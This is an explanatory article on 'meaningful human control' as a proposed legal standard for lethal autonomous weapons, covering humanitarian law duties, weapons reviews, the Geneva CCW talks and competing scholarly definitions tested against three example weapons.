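# Meaningful human control as a legal standard for lethal autonomous weapons

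## Autonomous weapons and the law that already applies to them

A lethal autonomous weapon system (an autonomous weapon) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage (apply force to) targets without intervention by a human operator. Simple autonomous weapons have existed for a long time, and armed forces already use more advanced ones, mostly to destroy incoming missiles. Diplomats took up the subject because such weapons may soon be used much more widely, against vehicles, buildings and people in places where civilians live. Many states and campaign groups want international law to require "meaningful human control" over them. No treaty defines that phrase, and its supporters do not all mean the same thing by it. International humanitarian law (humanitarian law), which governs how wars are fought, already applies to autonomous weapons, as it does to every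 other weapon.

### How an autonomous weapon works

The British non-governmental group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. Its *Target profiles* (2020) breaks the process of applying force into three steps. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, the system analyses the data, and if the data meet certain conditions, it applies force at a particular time and place. All three steps happen inside an "envelope" of time and space in which no human takes part.

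The conditions make up a "target profile", which might consist of the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, or its speed and direction, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). (The ICRC, or International Committee of the Red Cross, promotes humanitarian law and has a mandate to protect the victims of war.) A loitering munition, for example, is a flying weapon that circles until it finds something to strike. If an operator sends one over a valley for an hour with the profile of an armoured vehicle, she knows that it may hit anything there that matches, but not how many such vehicles there will be, if any, where each will stand, or who will be next to it. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* states, "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user."

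A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. A landmine has a sensor and a very crude target profile, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. It also counts some loitering munitions, the close-in guns that shoot down missiles, and the active protection systems that intercept projectiles. Apart from mines, most of these weapons have so far operated under fairly tight limits, against plainly military objects in areas without civilians, with a person watching who can stop them. Machine learning makes the user's position harder because software that builds its own model from data may respond to features that nobody can name in advance, and some systems keep changing that model while in use.

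Several kinds of military technology resemble autonomous weapons but are not autonomous weapons themselves. Cottier (2023) explains in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, that a remotely piloted drone may fly a programmed route and even track a vehicle automatically, but a human chooses the target or decides to use force. The ICRC treats software that analyses images and recommends targets separately because a person still decides whether to attack. The same goes for a weapon that is autonomous only in navigation. A "fire-and-forget" homing missile is a closer case, since nobody intervenes after launch, but Cottier still excludes it because a human has already decided which target, or which specific group of targets, it will hit.

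Military writers often classify weapons by the human's role. A human "in the loop" decides on each target or specific group of targets. A human "on the loop" supervises while the weapon selects and engages targets, and can halt it. With a human "out of the loop", no one can intervene. Cottier reports that at least 30 countries use supervised defensive systems, because missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. These labels are useful but, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cautions, they are not agreed legal categories, and a weapon's design may not reveal how much control a person had in a particular attack.

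On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India, relaying an investigation by The New York Times, reports that human operators directed the drone towards the station and that software on board then selected the object to hit, apparently some propane tanks. Investigators inferred this from the wreckage, which contained a small Nvidia computer and what looked like visual-recognition software. If they are right, it is debatable whether a human decided to strike this target.

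Governments have had the same argument in drafting a definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that conducts the talks in Geneva, covers any system that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition applies even if an operator sets the parameters of the target, and even if the user means only to damage objects. Before the group adopted its final text in September 2026, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He also explained that a weapon is autonomous if it determines which objects to strike within a category of targets, as opposed to striking a group that the attackers have themselves determined, such as one particular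 formation.

Exactly which systems the definition covers remains unsettled. Cottier leaves out automatic systems whose action is totally predictable, while the ICRC includes mines. The 2025 draft left room to exclude certain types of system later. These differences matter less than they might seem to, because every version covers the central case, in which a person activates the weapon and sensor data later determine what it strikes.

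### The three duties in attack

Humanitarian law bans some weapons outright, including those that cannot be directed at a specific military target and those whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. An autonomous weapon with either defect is already unlawful. If a weapon is not banned, the law still regulates its use, imposing three main duties on anyone who plans, orders or carries out an attack.

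Distinction means striking only military targets, never civilians or civilian objects. If a weapon identifies targets by the outline of an army lorry, its user needs good grounds for thinking it will not hit a farmer's lorry of the same build.

Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects. A single enemy lorry is a military target, but destroying it beside a crowded bus station would very probably break this rule.

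Precautions are the feasible steps that reduce civilian harm, such as checking the target, choosing how and when to attack, and calling off the attack if circumstances change. An army that can bomb a depot at night, after the civilian workers have gone home, should not bomb it at noon without a good reason.

How far a machine could perform the tasks behind these duties is an open question. Cottier thinks a well-designed autonomous weapon aimed solely at military targets could respect distinction. For proportionality, he considers at least a minimum of human control indispensable, because weighing lives against military advantage depends on values and on interpreting the situation. Precautions, in his view, require a weapon predictable enough for its users to adjust or cancel its effects.

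The ICRC goes further, holding that all three duties presuppose human judgement about the particular context. It argues that even distinction becomes hard when a weapon attacks objects that are military only because of how they are used, unlike warships or radars, which are military by nature. A house with a command post inside, for example, looks like any other house. People are harder still, because a soldier who surrenders or lies wounded is no longer a lawful target, and either can happen seconds before a strike.

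Some hope that such weapons might reduce civilian harm. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks for a panel at a Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) agreed that they could eventually comply with humanitarian law better than human soldiers do. She presented this as a technical possibility and doubted that anyone was investing enough in the controls needed to achieve it. She also observed that people "in the loop" had arguably planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars. Human involvement therefore does not guarantee lawful conduct.

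The GGE on LAWS draft states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". This holds however capable machines become, so a person who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon is criminally responsible for it. The difficulty is that the person who must judge whether a strike is lawful has to do so before knowing what the strike will be.

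According to the ICRC, this means a commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. She must also allow for changes she could reasonably foresee, such as the school bus that uses the valley road at four o'clock in the earlier example. The larger the area and the longer the period, the more possible strikes she has to assess, and at some point the assessment stops being credible. The ICRC therefore concludes that users can comply only under strict limits on where, when and against what the weapon operates. It is campaigning for a new treaty, and not every government accepts its reading of the law, but the difficulty of assessing so many possible strikes exists on any reading.

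### The weapons review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This check, called a weapons review, takes place before the weapon reaches the battlefield. The organisation Article 36 took its name from this provision. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the protocol does not require it to publish the result. The 2025 draft encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrecy.

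The treaty duty to review new weapons binds only parties to the protocol, and Turkey is not one. On the day the expert group adopted its final text, the Turkish delegate said for the record that each state would carry out reviews in accordance with its own obligations. He added that Turkey's acceptance of the text did not amount to recognising a rule of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The United States has not ratified the protocol either, though its armed forces review new weapons under their own policy.

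Reviewing a rifle is fairly simple, but reviewers of an autonomous weapon need to know how it will perform where the army means to use it. The GGE on LAWS draft therefore also calls for realistic simulations, and for a new review whenever a modification significantly affects how the system identifies, selects and engages targets. This procedure is harder to apply to a system that continues to learn after activation, because the system may no longer be in the form the reviewers approved.

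Conroy regards stronger reviews as the easiest improvement, and believes that many ethical concerns would be resolved if developers made sure that armies could use their weapons lawfully. That probably expects too much of a review. A review can establish that a weapon is capable of lawful use, but the commander must still judge whether a particular attack will be lawful. Conroy adds that lawful use of a weapon can still have effects that horrify those who live through them.

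### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or prohibits weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its specific rules are in protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place each year from 2014 to 2016. In 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the expert group, or GGE on LAWS). The group is open to all parties to the convention, and other states, international organisations and non-governmental groups may also take part.

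The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block what all the others want. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 70 parties supported negotiating a binding treaty by September 2026, which is a majority but falls short of consensus. In November, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal form open.

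Campaigners accuse some governments of using the consensus rule to block progress. Turkey, by contrast, considers consensus within the CCW the most productive approach. This view has some merit, because a treaty that the main military powers refused to join would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. But consensus also requires wording that every government can accept, including those that believe no new law is necessary.

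"Meaningful human control" became central to these talks because humanitarian law places duties on people, while an autonomous weapon chooses the particular target in their place. The phrase refers to whatever control people must keep. By 2019 the expert group had agreed that human judgement is essential to lawful use, but not on how much is needed or when.

The dispute over the phrase centres on three questions. The first is whether it is too vague to work as law. A legal requirement has to tell a commander what she may do, and the word "meaningful" does not specify how much she must know about a strike or how late she must be able to stop it. The second is whether the requirement needs a moral foundation or can rest on existing humanitarian law. If the three duties already demand human judgement, as the ICRC argues, a rule on human control may only spell out what the law contains. But if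 a sufficiently accurate weapon could satisfy all three, anyone who still insists on a human decision needs a moral reason for it. The third is whether strict legal tests let technical capability determine how armies use such weapons. A test that permits an autonomous weapon whenever it can be used in line with existing humanitarian law will permit more of them as sensors and software improve, even if no government has decided that it should.

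## What "meaningful human control" is taken to mean

Article 36 first used the phrase in April 2013, in a paper on British government policy towards autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) summarises that paper's three requirements as information, action and accountability. The operator and others who plan an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason any particular object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

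The phrase became popular with diplomats partly because it let them set aside a dispute over how to define "autonomous". British Ministry of Defence doctrine reserved the word for systems that understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing or foreseeable weapon does. The US Department of Defense defined the word by what a weapon does once activated, which included several weapons already in service. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), point out that governments that disagree about what counts as autonomous can still negotiate over what people must do when they use a weapon.

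By 2016 Article 36 had developed the idea more fully from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts her, without understanding what is going on, is not in control in a substantive sense. Article 36 concluded that some human control is necessary and that it must reach a threshold. The word "meaningful" indicates that there is a threshold but does not specify where it lies. Article 36 accepted that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open, and presented "meaningful human control" as a way to organise the debate.

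Its 2016 paper for the Geneva talks also named four "key elements":

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It responds in expected ways, seldom fails, does no unacceptable harm when it does fail, and makes sense to the people who use it in practice.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- People exercise judgement and act in time, and there is a potential for timely intervention afterwards.
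- There is accountability to a certain standard, which extends beyond the commander to the organisations that produce and maintain the weapon.

The first element was new, since the 2013 list had concerned only people, and so was the possibility of intervening after launch. All four elements are matters of degree. Like the ICRC, Article 36 argues that control weakens as the area and duration of operation grow, at least when the surroundings are equally complex, because someone may walk into the area or the commander's aims may change. Surroundings matter too, because a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a few streets.

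Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over "individual attacks". Humanitarian law requires people to judge each attack as a unit. An attack may include several strikes on several objects, but it needs some boundary in space, time or purpose. If an army treated a month of strikes across a province as one attack, a single decision at the start would cover all of them, including some that no commander would have approved separately. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would encourage armies to stretch the term in this way, and intended the requirement partly to prevent it.

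In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Moyes treat what humans should control as an open question. It might be the technology itself or the wider situation in which people use it. They focus on attacks, but argue that control during an attack depends on design and training beforehand and on holding people to account afterwards.

### Three test weapons

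Three weapons help show where the definitions differ. The first is an automatic gun on a warship, such as the American Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles. The crew switches the gun on when expecting an attack, watches it and can switch it off, but does not approve each burst of fire.

The second example is Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition that can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. Its operators do not have to intervene once they have activated it. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that during an unsupervised flight, the enemy may move a mobile radar from empty country to a site near a school or hospital.

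The third weapon is an imaginary small drone that an infantry unit releases over the edge of a town. For half an hour, it searches for anything that matches a sensor profile of a person carrying a rifle, and it attacks the first match without human approval.

### How much the user must know

The most demanding definition came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics critical of military robots, in May 2014. According to Horowitz and Scharre, it set three minimum standards. The commander of the attack must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the surroundings and be able to respond to any changes since the attack was planned. People must be actively and mentally engaged in the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what other harm might result. They must also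 have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

Horowitz and Scharre reply that hardly anyone in the history of war has had this much control. A soldier who fired a catapult could not see everything around the target or call back the stone. They argue that a definition that excludes most ordinary weapons cannot identify what is new about autonomous ones.

One approach starts from how armed forces already exercise control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and relies entirely on sensors and computers. In a planned air strike, commanders, lawyers and staff choose the target, and the pilot only carries out the mission. In both cases, somebody makes an informed decision and answers for it. By contrast, a person in a closed room might be ordered to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, that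 person has fired it but has no meaningful control over it.

Horowitz and Scharre derive three components of meaningful human control from such cases, none of which requires a means of recalling the weapon. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

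The ship's gun passes, as intended. Its crew controls it by setting the rules for engagement, deciding when to switch it on and watching it work. Whether the radar-seeking munition passes depends on what the commander knows about the area. She may know enough in a desert with a few mapped air defence sites, but probably not in a populated province where radars keep moving. Even the drone could pass in principle, if its users had good grounds to believe that everyone it might attack would be a lawful target.

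The advantage of this approach is that armies might accept it. Its weakness is that if every weapon now in uncontroversial use has to satisfy the definition, the definition cannot show that people already have too little control over one of them. Roff and Moyes treat it as an open question how far current practice should shape future expectations.

### Whether the weapon responds to human reasons

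In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions that do not depend on what an operator does at the last moment. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The "tracing" condition requires that any outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

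Suppose the radar is now next to a hospital, which gives the commander a strong reason to hold back. If the munition would strike in the same way without the hospital there, it does not track her reasons, and she lacks control even if she approved the flight carefully. A system that reliably held back in such cases could satisfy the condition with nobody watching it. The theory therefore explains why having a person present is not enough for control and may not always be necessary. It is harder to use as a legal test, because somebody must first decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably a weapon must respond to them.

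### Three functions and five levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini, an international lawyer and a philosopher of science and technology, identify three functions for the human. As "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a human would easily spot. A machine that performs better than soldiers on average might therefore still make disastrous mistakes that a person would have caught.

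As an "accountability attractor", the human keeps enough control for a court to hold someone criminally responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander may have had neither if her weapon did something she could not have foreseen. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions affecting the life, bodily integrity and property of people in a conflict, including enemy soldiers.

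The two authors doubt that one level of control can secure all this for every weapon. The Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise control at the planning stage, seems to them too permissive for a munition that then loiters for hours. A ban on all autonomy would go too far the other way and remove the ship's gun. They propose rules that fix the level of control according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. An earlier version, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), sets out five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

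1. A person selects and engages the targets and initiates any attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects targets, and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages targets while a person supervises, with the power to override it and abort the attack.
5. A program selects targets and attacks on the basis of the mission defined at activation, with no further human involvement.

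Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon, but states could agree internationally on exceptions for particular kinds of weapon and use. The 2019 version would allow level 4 for purely defensive weapons, and the 2021 version narrows this to defence against objects such as shells and missiles. Level 3 could suffice for a planned strike, where people have already chosen the target and need only confirm that nothing has changed. It could also suffice for weapons used against people in places without civilians, such as the robotic sentries on South Korea's border with the North, because an operator can still check whether a target has surrendered or is wounded. If a weapon loiters, uses machine learning or operates in a swarm, that is a reason to keep to levels 1 and 2.

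Amoroso and Tamburrini exclude level 5 unless the limits of time and space are so tight that people clearly still make the targeting decisions. An operator who fires a salvo of British Brimstone missiles at a particular line of tanks has chosen the targets, even if the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank. Brimstone also has a mode in which it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has marked. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the missile chooses the targets in that mode, though they call the case borderline. They report that an earlier Brimstone, which had only this mode, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

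### From principles to practical measures

Researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross have tried to turn the principle into measures that an army could apply. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, hold that the user needs reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place where she uses it, and must exercise her own judgement and intent in the specific attack. They divide the means of achieving this into three types:

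- Limits on the weapon include the kinds of target it may attack, how long and over what area it may operate, how large its effects are, and how it shuts down if something goes wrong.
- Controls on the environment keep civilians out of reach, for example by means of an exclusion zone at sea or barriers and warnings on land.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let people supervise the weapon and intervene.

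Most situations call for all three types of control, but one can partly make up for weakness in another. When many missiles approach a ship, the crew can't think fast enough to supervise the gun well, so stricter limits on its targets and surroundings have to compensate. If an enemy jams the link to a distant weapon and ends supervision altogether, the limits built into the weapon matter more.

The trade-off has a limit when the targets are people, because no profile or exclusion zone set beforehand can account for someone who surrenders or is wounded at the last second. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think that weapons aimed at people are likely to need human supervision or direct human control in all circumstances. They accept that supervision might be unnecessary in a few narrow cases for weapons aimed at objects.

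*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) combines earlier proposals into a framework in which one step supports the next. The first step is awareness, a thorough knowledge of the weapon and the situation on the ground. Awareness informs "weaponeering" (matching a weapon and its settings to a target) and control over the context of use. Awareness and control of the context make prediction possible, and these steps together lead to accountability.

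A commander who learns that the enemy has begun to park its radars near villages can shorten the munition's flight and shrink its search area until she can predict what it will hit. If she still cannot predict this, she should not launch it. An operator can also follow every procedure and still lack control if her awareness fails. Kwik lists ways this happens: poor understanding of the system, too little knowledge of the surroundings, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough checking.

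### Neighbouring phrases

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's place in the process, not whether she understands enough to exercise meaningful control. The person with the light bulb is in the loop because no shot occurs without her, yet she has no meaningful control. The gun's crew is only on the loop, but its control is meaningful under most definitions. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a weapon that needs human approval for every strike can still be, in effect, an autonomous weapon if the human rubber-stamps the machine's calculation.

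The American wording is older than Article 36's. Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012, required designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them could apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed platforms and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select humans as targets. Unsupervised weapons could apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, and only against objects. But Amoroso and Tamburrini stress that senior officials could authorise exceptions to all of these rules.

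The department updated the directive in 2023 and kept the phrase about appropriate levels. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 edition as the source of the most common definition of an autonomous weapon.

"Judgment" suggests less than "control", because a commander can judge carefully before launch and then be unable to act on a change of mind. In practice the gap is smaller, because the directive also calls for realistic testing, time limits, operator training and clear procedures for switching a system off, as Horowitz and Scharre note. The main difference is that "appropriate" lets the level of judgement vary with the circumstances and leaves the American government to decide what is appropriate. The drafts from the Geneva talks combine elements of both phrases in "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

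Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". Under mission command, a doctrine common in Western armies, a commander states an operation's purpose, its limits and the result she wants, and lets her subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines. They define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly supervises a system and can intervene in what it does. They think such control gives up the speed of autonomous systems and fails when an enemy cuts communications.

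They illustrate this with a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. Its commander orders it to consult her about any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. When a fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the vehicle's message fails to get through and it goes ahead anyway. The commander approves the detour when she learns of it. This seems sensible for an ambulance, but a weapon that did the same would exceed its authority while no one could reach it, which is the situation that supporters of human control want to prevent. The contrast also depends on a narrow idea of control, since Boulanin and colleagues count limits set before launch as control too, and recommend them for when the link fails.

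### Where the definitions agree and where they split

Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on surveys by Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Eklund, find four features that recur in definitions of meaningful human control: trained and informed operators, a means of intervening in time, a predictable and well-tested weapon, and accountability from design to disposal. Article 36's 2016 list is similar. Writers agree less on intervention than on the other three features. Horowitz and Scharre reject any general duty to be able to recall a weapon, while Roff and Moyes would let another machine intervene if a human were too slow.

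In the table below, "stated" marks a judgement that the source itself makes about that kind of weapon. The other entries come from applying the definition's wording to the three weapons as described above.

| Definition | Ship's gun | Radar-seeking munition | Person-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2016) | Passes: brief use, and the crew can stop it | Doubtful: nobody has assessed the radar it will strike | Fails: nobody has assessed the person, and a town changes quickly |
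| ICRAC (2014) | Fails on a strict reading: no time to deliberate | Fails | Fails |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes (stated) | Depends on what the commander knows about the area | Depends on the same, and very hard to satisfy in a town |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if it responds to the difference between a missile and a friendly aircraft | Fails if a nearby hospital makes no difference to it | Fails if it cannot respond to surrender or wounds |
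| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes at level 4, if states agree on the exception (stated) | Fails, as level 5 | Fails, as level 5 |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Passes with strict limits on targets and surroundings (stated) | Needs a small area, a short flight and probably supervision | Probably fails without supervision or direct control (stated) |
| Kwik | Passes if the crew can predict what it will hit | Depends on whether the commander can predict the strike | Depends on the same, and very hard to satisfy in a town |
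| Directive 3000.09 (2012 edition) | Permitted under supervision (stated) | Needs an exception from senior officials | Needs an exception from senior officials |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Passes | Could pass if orders set clear bounds | Could pass if orders set clear bounds |

ICRAC, Article 36, and Horowitz and Scharre disagree about how much control over the naval gun is enough. All three definitions concern control over the attack, but they differ on how much the crew must know and how much time it needs to think. Only ICRAC's definition would exclude this type of weapon, which navies have used for decades with little controversy.

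Whether the radar-seeking munition is under human control depends on what people are supposed to control. Nobody controls the particular strike, because nobody has judged the radar that the munition will hit, but the commander may control the whole search quite closely, including its area, duration and type of target. Article 36 and Amoroso and Tamburrini focus on the strike, whereas the Dutch approach and Hepworth and colleagues focus on the plan or mission. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether control lies with the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders a particular attack, or even the people who design the weapon. Two governments could therefore both endorse "meaningful human control" and have identical information about this munition, yet disagree about whether it is under such control.

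The drone example shows a disagreement about the purpose of control. If the drone's sensors could reliably recognise surrender and injury, and its users had good reason to expect only enemy fighters in the area, the three components that Horowitz and Scharre list could be present, because those components require only enough knowledge to ensure lawful use. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still reject the drone, because they reserve the decision to kill for a moral agent, however accurate the machine becomes.

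## Whether the phrase is too vague to be law

Governments have called "meaningful human control" vague for almost as long as they have discussed it. At the 2015 expert meeting in Geneva, several delegations doubted that the concept added anything, finding it "too vague, subjective and unclear". Someone at the same meeting accepted it as a policy but not as a legal criterion, because it might bring ambiguity into the law on targeting. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, cites both complaints and describes the disagreement behind them. The argument runs as follows:

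1. A legal standard must tell the people it binds what to do.
2. States read "meaningful human control" in incompatible ways.
3. The phrase therefore cannot guide a commander, nobody can enforce it, and no court could use it to find that a state had broken the law.

Crootof, a legal scholar, illustrates the second premise with three imaginary states. State X thinks an informed person must approve each action the weapon might take. State Y thinks it is enough for an operator to be able to watch the weapon and veto its actions. State Z thinks the original programming provides enough control. State Z's view is plausible, since Crootof cites a report that an American delegate implied in 2014 that humans would of course control autonomous weapons because they had programmed them.

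Suppose States X, Y and Z all sign a treaty that requires meaningful human control, and all own the Harpy NG, a munition that searches for radars for up to nine hours. Under its own interpretation of the treaty, State X may not launch the Harpy on an unsupervised flight. State Y may launch it only if an operator is watching and can call it off, and State Z may launch it as it is. All three can sincerely claim to be obeying the treaty.

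The conclusion also depends on the disagreement lasting. States often adopt a term before they agree on its meaning and settle much of that meaning later. Whether they could do so here depends on what is wrong with the phrase, and critics often treat three different complaints as one.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing detail

A phrase is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings. States X and Z disagree because they apply different tests, not because the case is borderline, and they would still disagree however much they learned about a particular weapon. Negotiators can end this kind of dispute only by choosing one meaning.

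Some of the ambiguity is grammatical. In a statement on the chair's 2026 draft, Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended linking "human" to both "judgment" and "control". If "human" applied only to "judgment", a government could say that the weapon's own program supplied the control. The United States had already argued in 2024 that software and autonomous functions can provide the control that humanitarian law requires.

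A phrase is vague if it clearly applies to some cases and clearly doesn't apply to others, with no sharp line between them. Crootof's clear example of meaningful human control is a well-informed person who approves everything a weapon does. The opposite example is a person who only pushes a button and would probably also be made a scapegoat. An operator with 20 seconds to check a target against one blurred image might or might not have meaningful control. Drafting can reduce the number of doubtful cases, but someone will still have to decide those that remain.

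The phrase also lacks details that negotiators could add. It does not specify who in the chain of command must have control, what training they need, or whether the weapon must have an off switch. The chair's draft filled some of these gaps, for instance by providing that only a human may change the system's targets and mission parameters. Crootof warns that extra detail tends to shift the argument to the new terms. If states adopted Horowitz and Scharre's proposed definition, they would argue about what counts as an "informed" decision or "sufficient" information. She still considers this progress. An army can more easily test whether its operators have sufficient information about a target than whether their control is meaningful.

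Replacing the phrase does not solve these problems. *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022) reproduces a grid of the wording that delegations used in 2018. Its four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns can form 192 phrases, from "ensuring meaningful human control" to "preserving sufficient human supervision". When the chair's text used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead, delegates debated what that meant too (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025).

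The evidence for the second premise is therefore mostly evidence of ambiguity. If a treaty stated whether programming alone counts as control, and whether a veto is enough, much of the dispute between States X, Y and Z would disappear. The remaining dispute would come from vagueness, which the law deals with all the time.

### The American objection to "control"

The United States, the most prominent opponent of the phrase, has a different complaint. It argued in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's compilation of views from governments and others, that a focus on "control" would "obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". This seems to be a minority view. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reports that 36 of the 58 submissions from states, groups of states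 and international organisations favoured some standard of human control.

*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the expert group, argues that the main task is to make sure machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. According to the paper, control over the weapon sometimes helps achieve this and sometimes gets in the way.

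The paper points out that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon but press a button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike, which involves little or no judgement. Conversely, a machine can serve a person's intentions by taking control away. The paper's example is a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed.

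The button example is a good objection to the word "control" alone, but not to *meaningful* control. Article 36 started from the same example when it argued that pressing a button is not enough, and Kakko uses it to show what "meaningful" adds. The aircraft example is stronger, but it works because a pilot almost never wants to fly into the ground, so the machine does not need the pilot's confirmation. Shooting down a missile that is about to hit a ship is similar. A commander's intentions about a radar beside a school are less simple, and she may not know what she wants until she learns that the school is there.

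The American approach also includes much the same protection that supporters of meaningful human control want. The working paper explains that, under the US directive on autonomous weapons, even an attack on an authorised target can be "unintended" if circumstances have changed significantly, for example because the parties have agreed a ceasefire. A weapon must therefore complete its attack within the period its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further human input.

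The United States does not object to open terms as such. It readily describes "appropriate", the word used in its own directive, as flexible. With six allies, it has also proposed draft articles under which anyone who relies on a weapon's autonomous functions must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether this reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is, none of which is given a numerical threshold and all of which leave a great deal to judgement. The deeper disagreement, which a clearer definition would not settle, is over what the law already requires. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, the American delegation denied that humanitarian law contains any requirement of "human control" as such.

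### A framework for design and review

Masoud Zamani, who teaches international law at the University of British Columbia, makes a narrower criticism in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). He accepts the phrase as a framework for people who design and review weapons but doubts it can serve as a test on the battlefield.

He traces part of the trouble to the 2013 paper in which Article 36 introduced the phrase. The organisation first asked the British government to commit itself to meaningful human control over individual attacks, then asked it not to develop fully autonomous weapons that could attack without such control. Article 36 thus used the phrase both to describe a duty on those who use weapons and to define a class of weapons that nobody should build.

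Zamani finds a similar mixture in the elements of human control that the Secretary-General drew from states' submissions in 2024. Some are technical, such as the ability to change a system's mission or switch it off. Others refer back to the law, such as the ability to exercise judgement "to the extent required by" humanitarian law. It is unclear what this element adds if it refers to existing law, and states have not yet written any new law that it could refer to instead.

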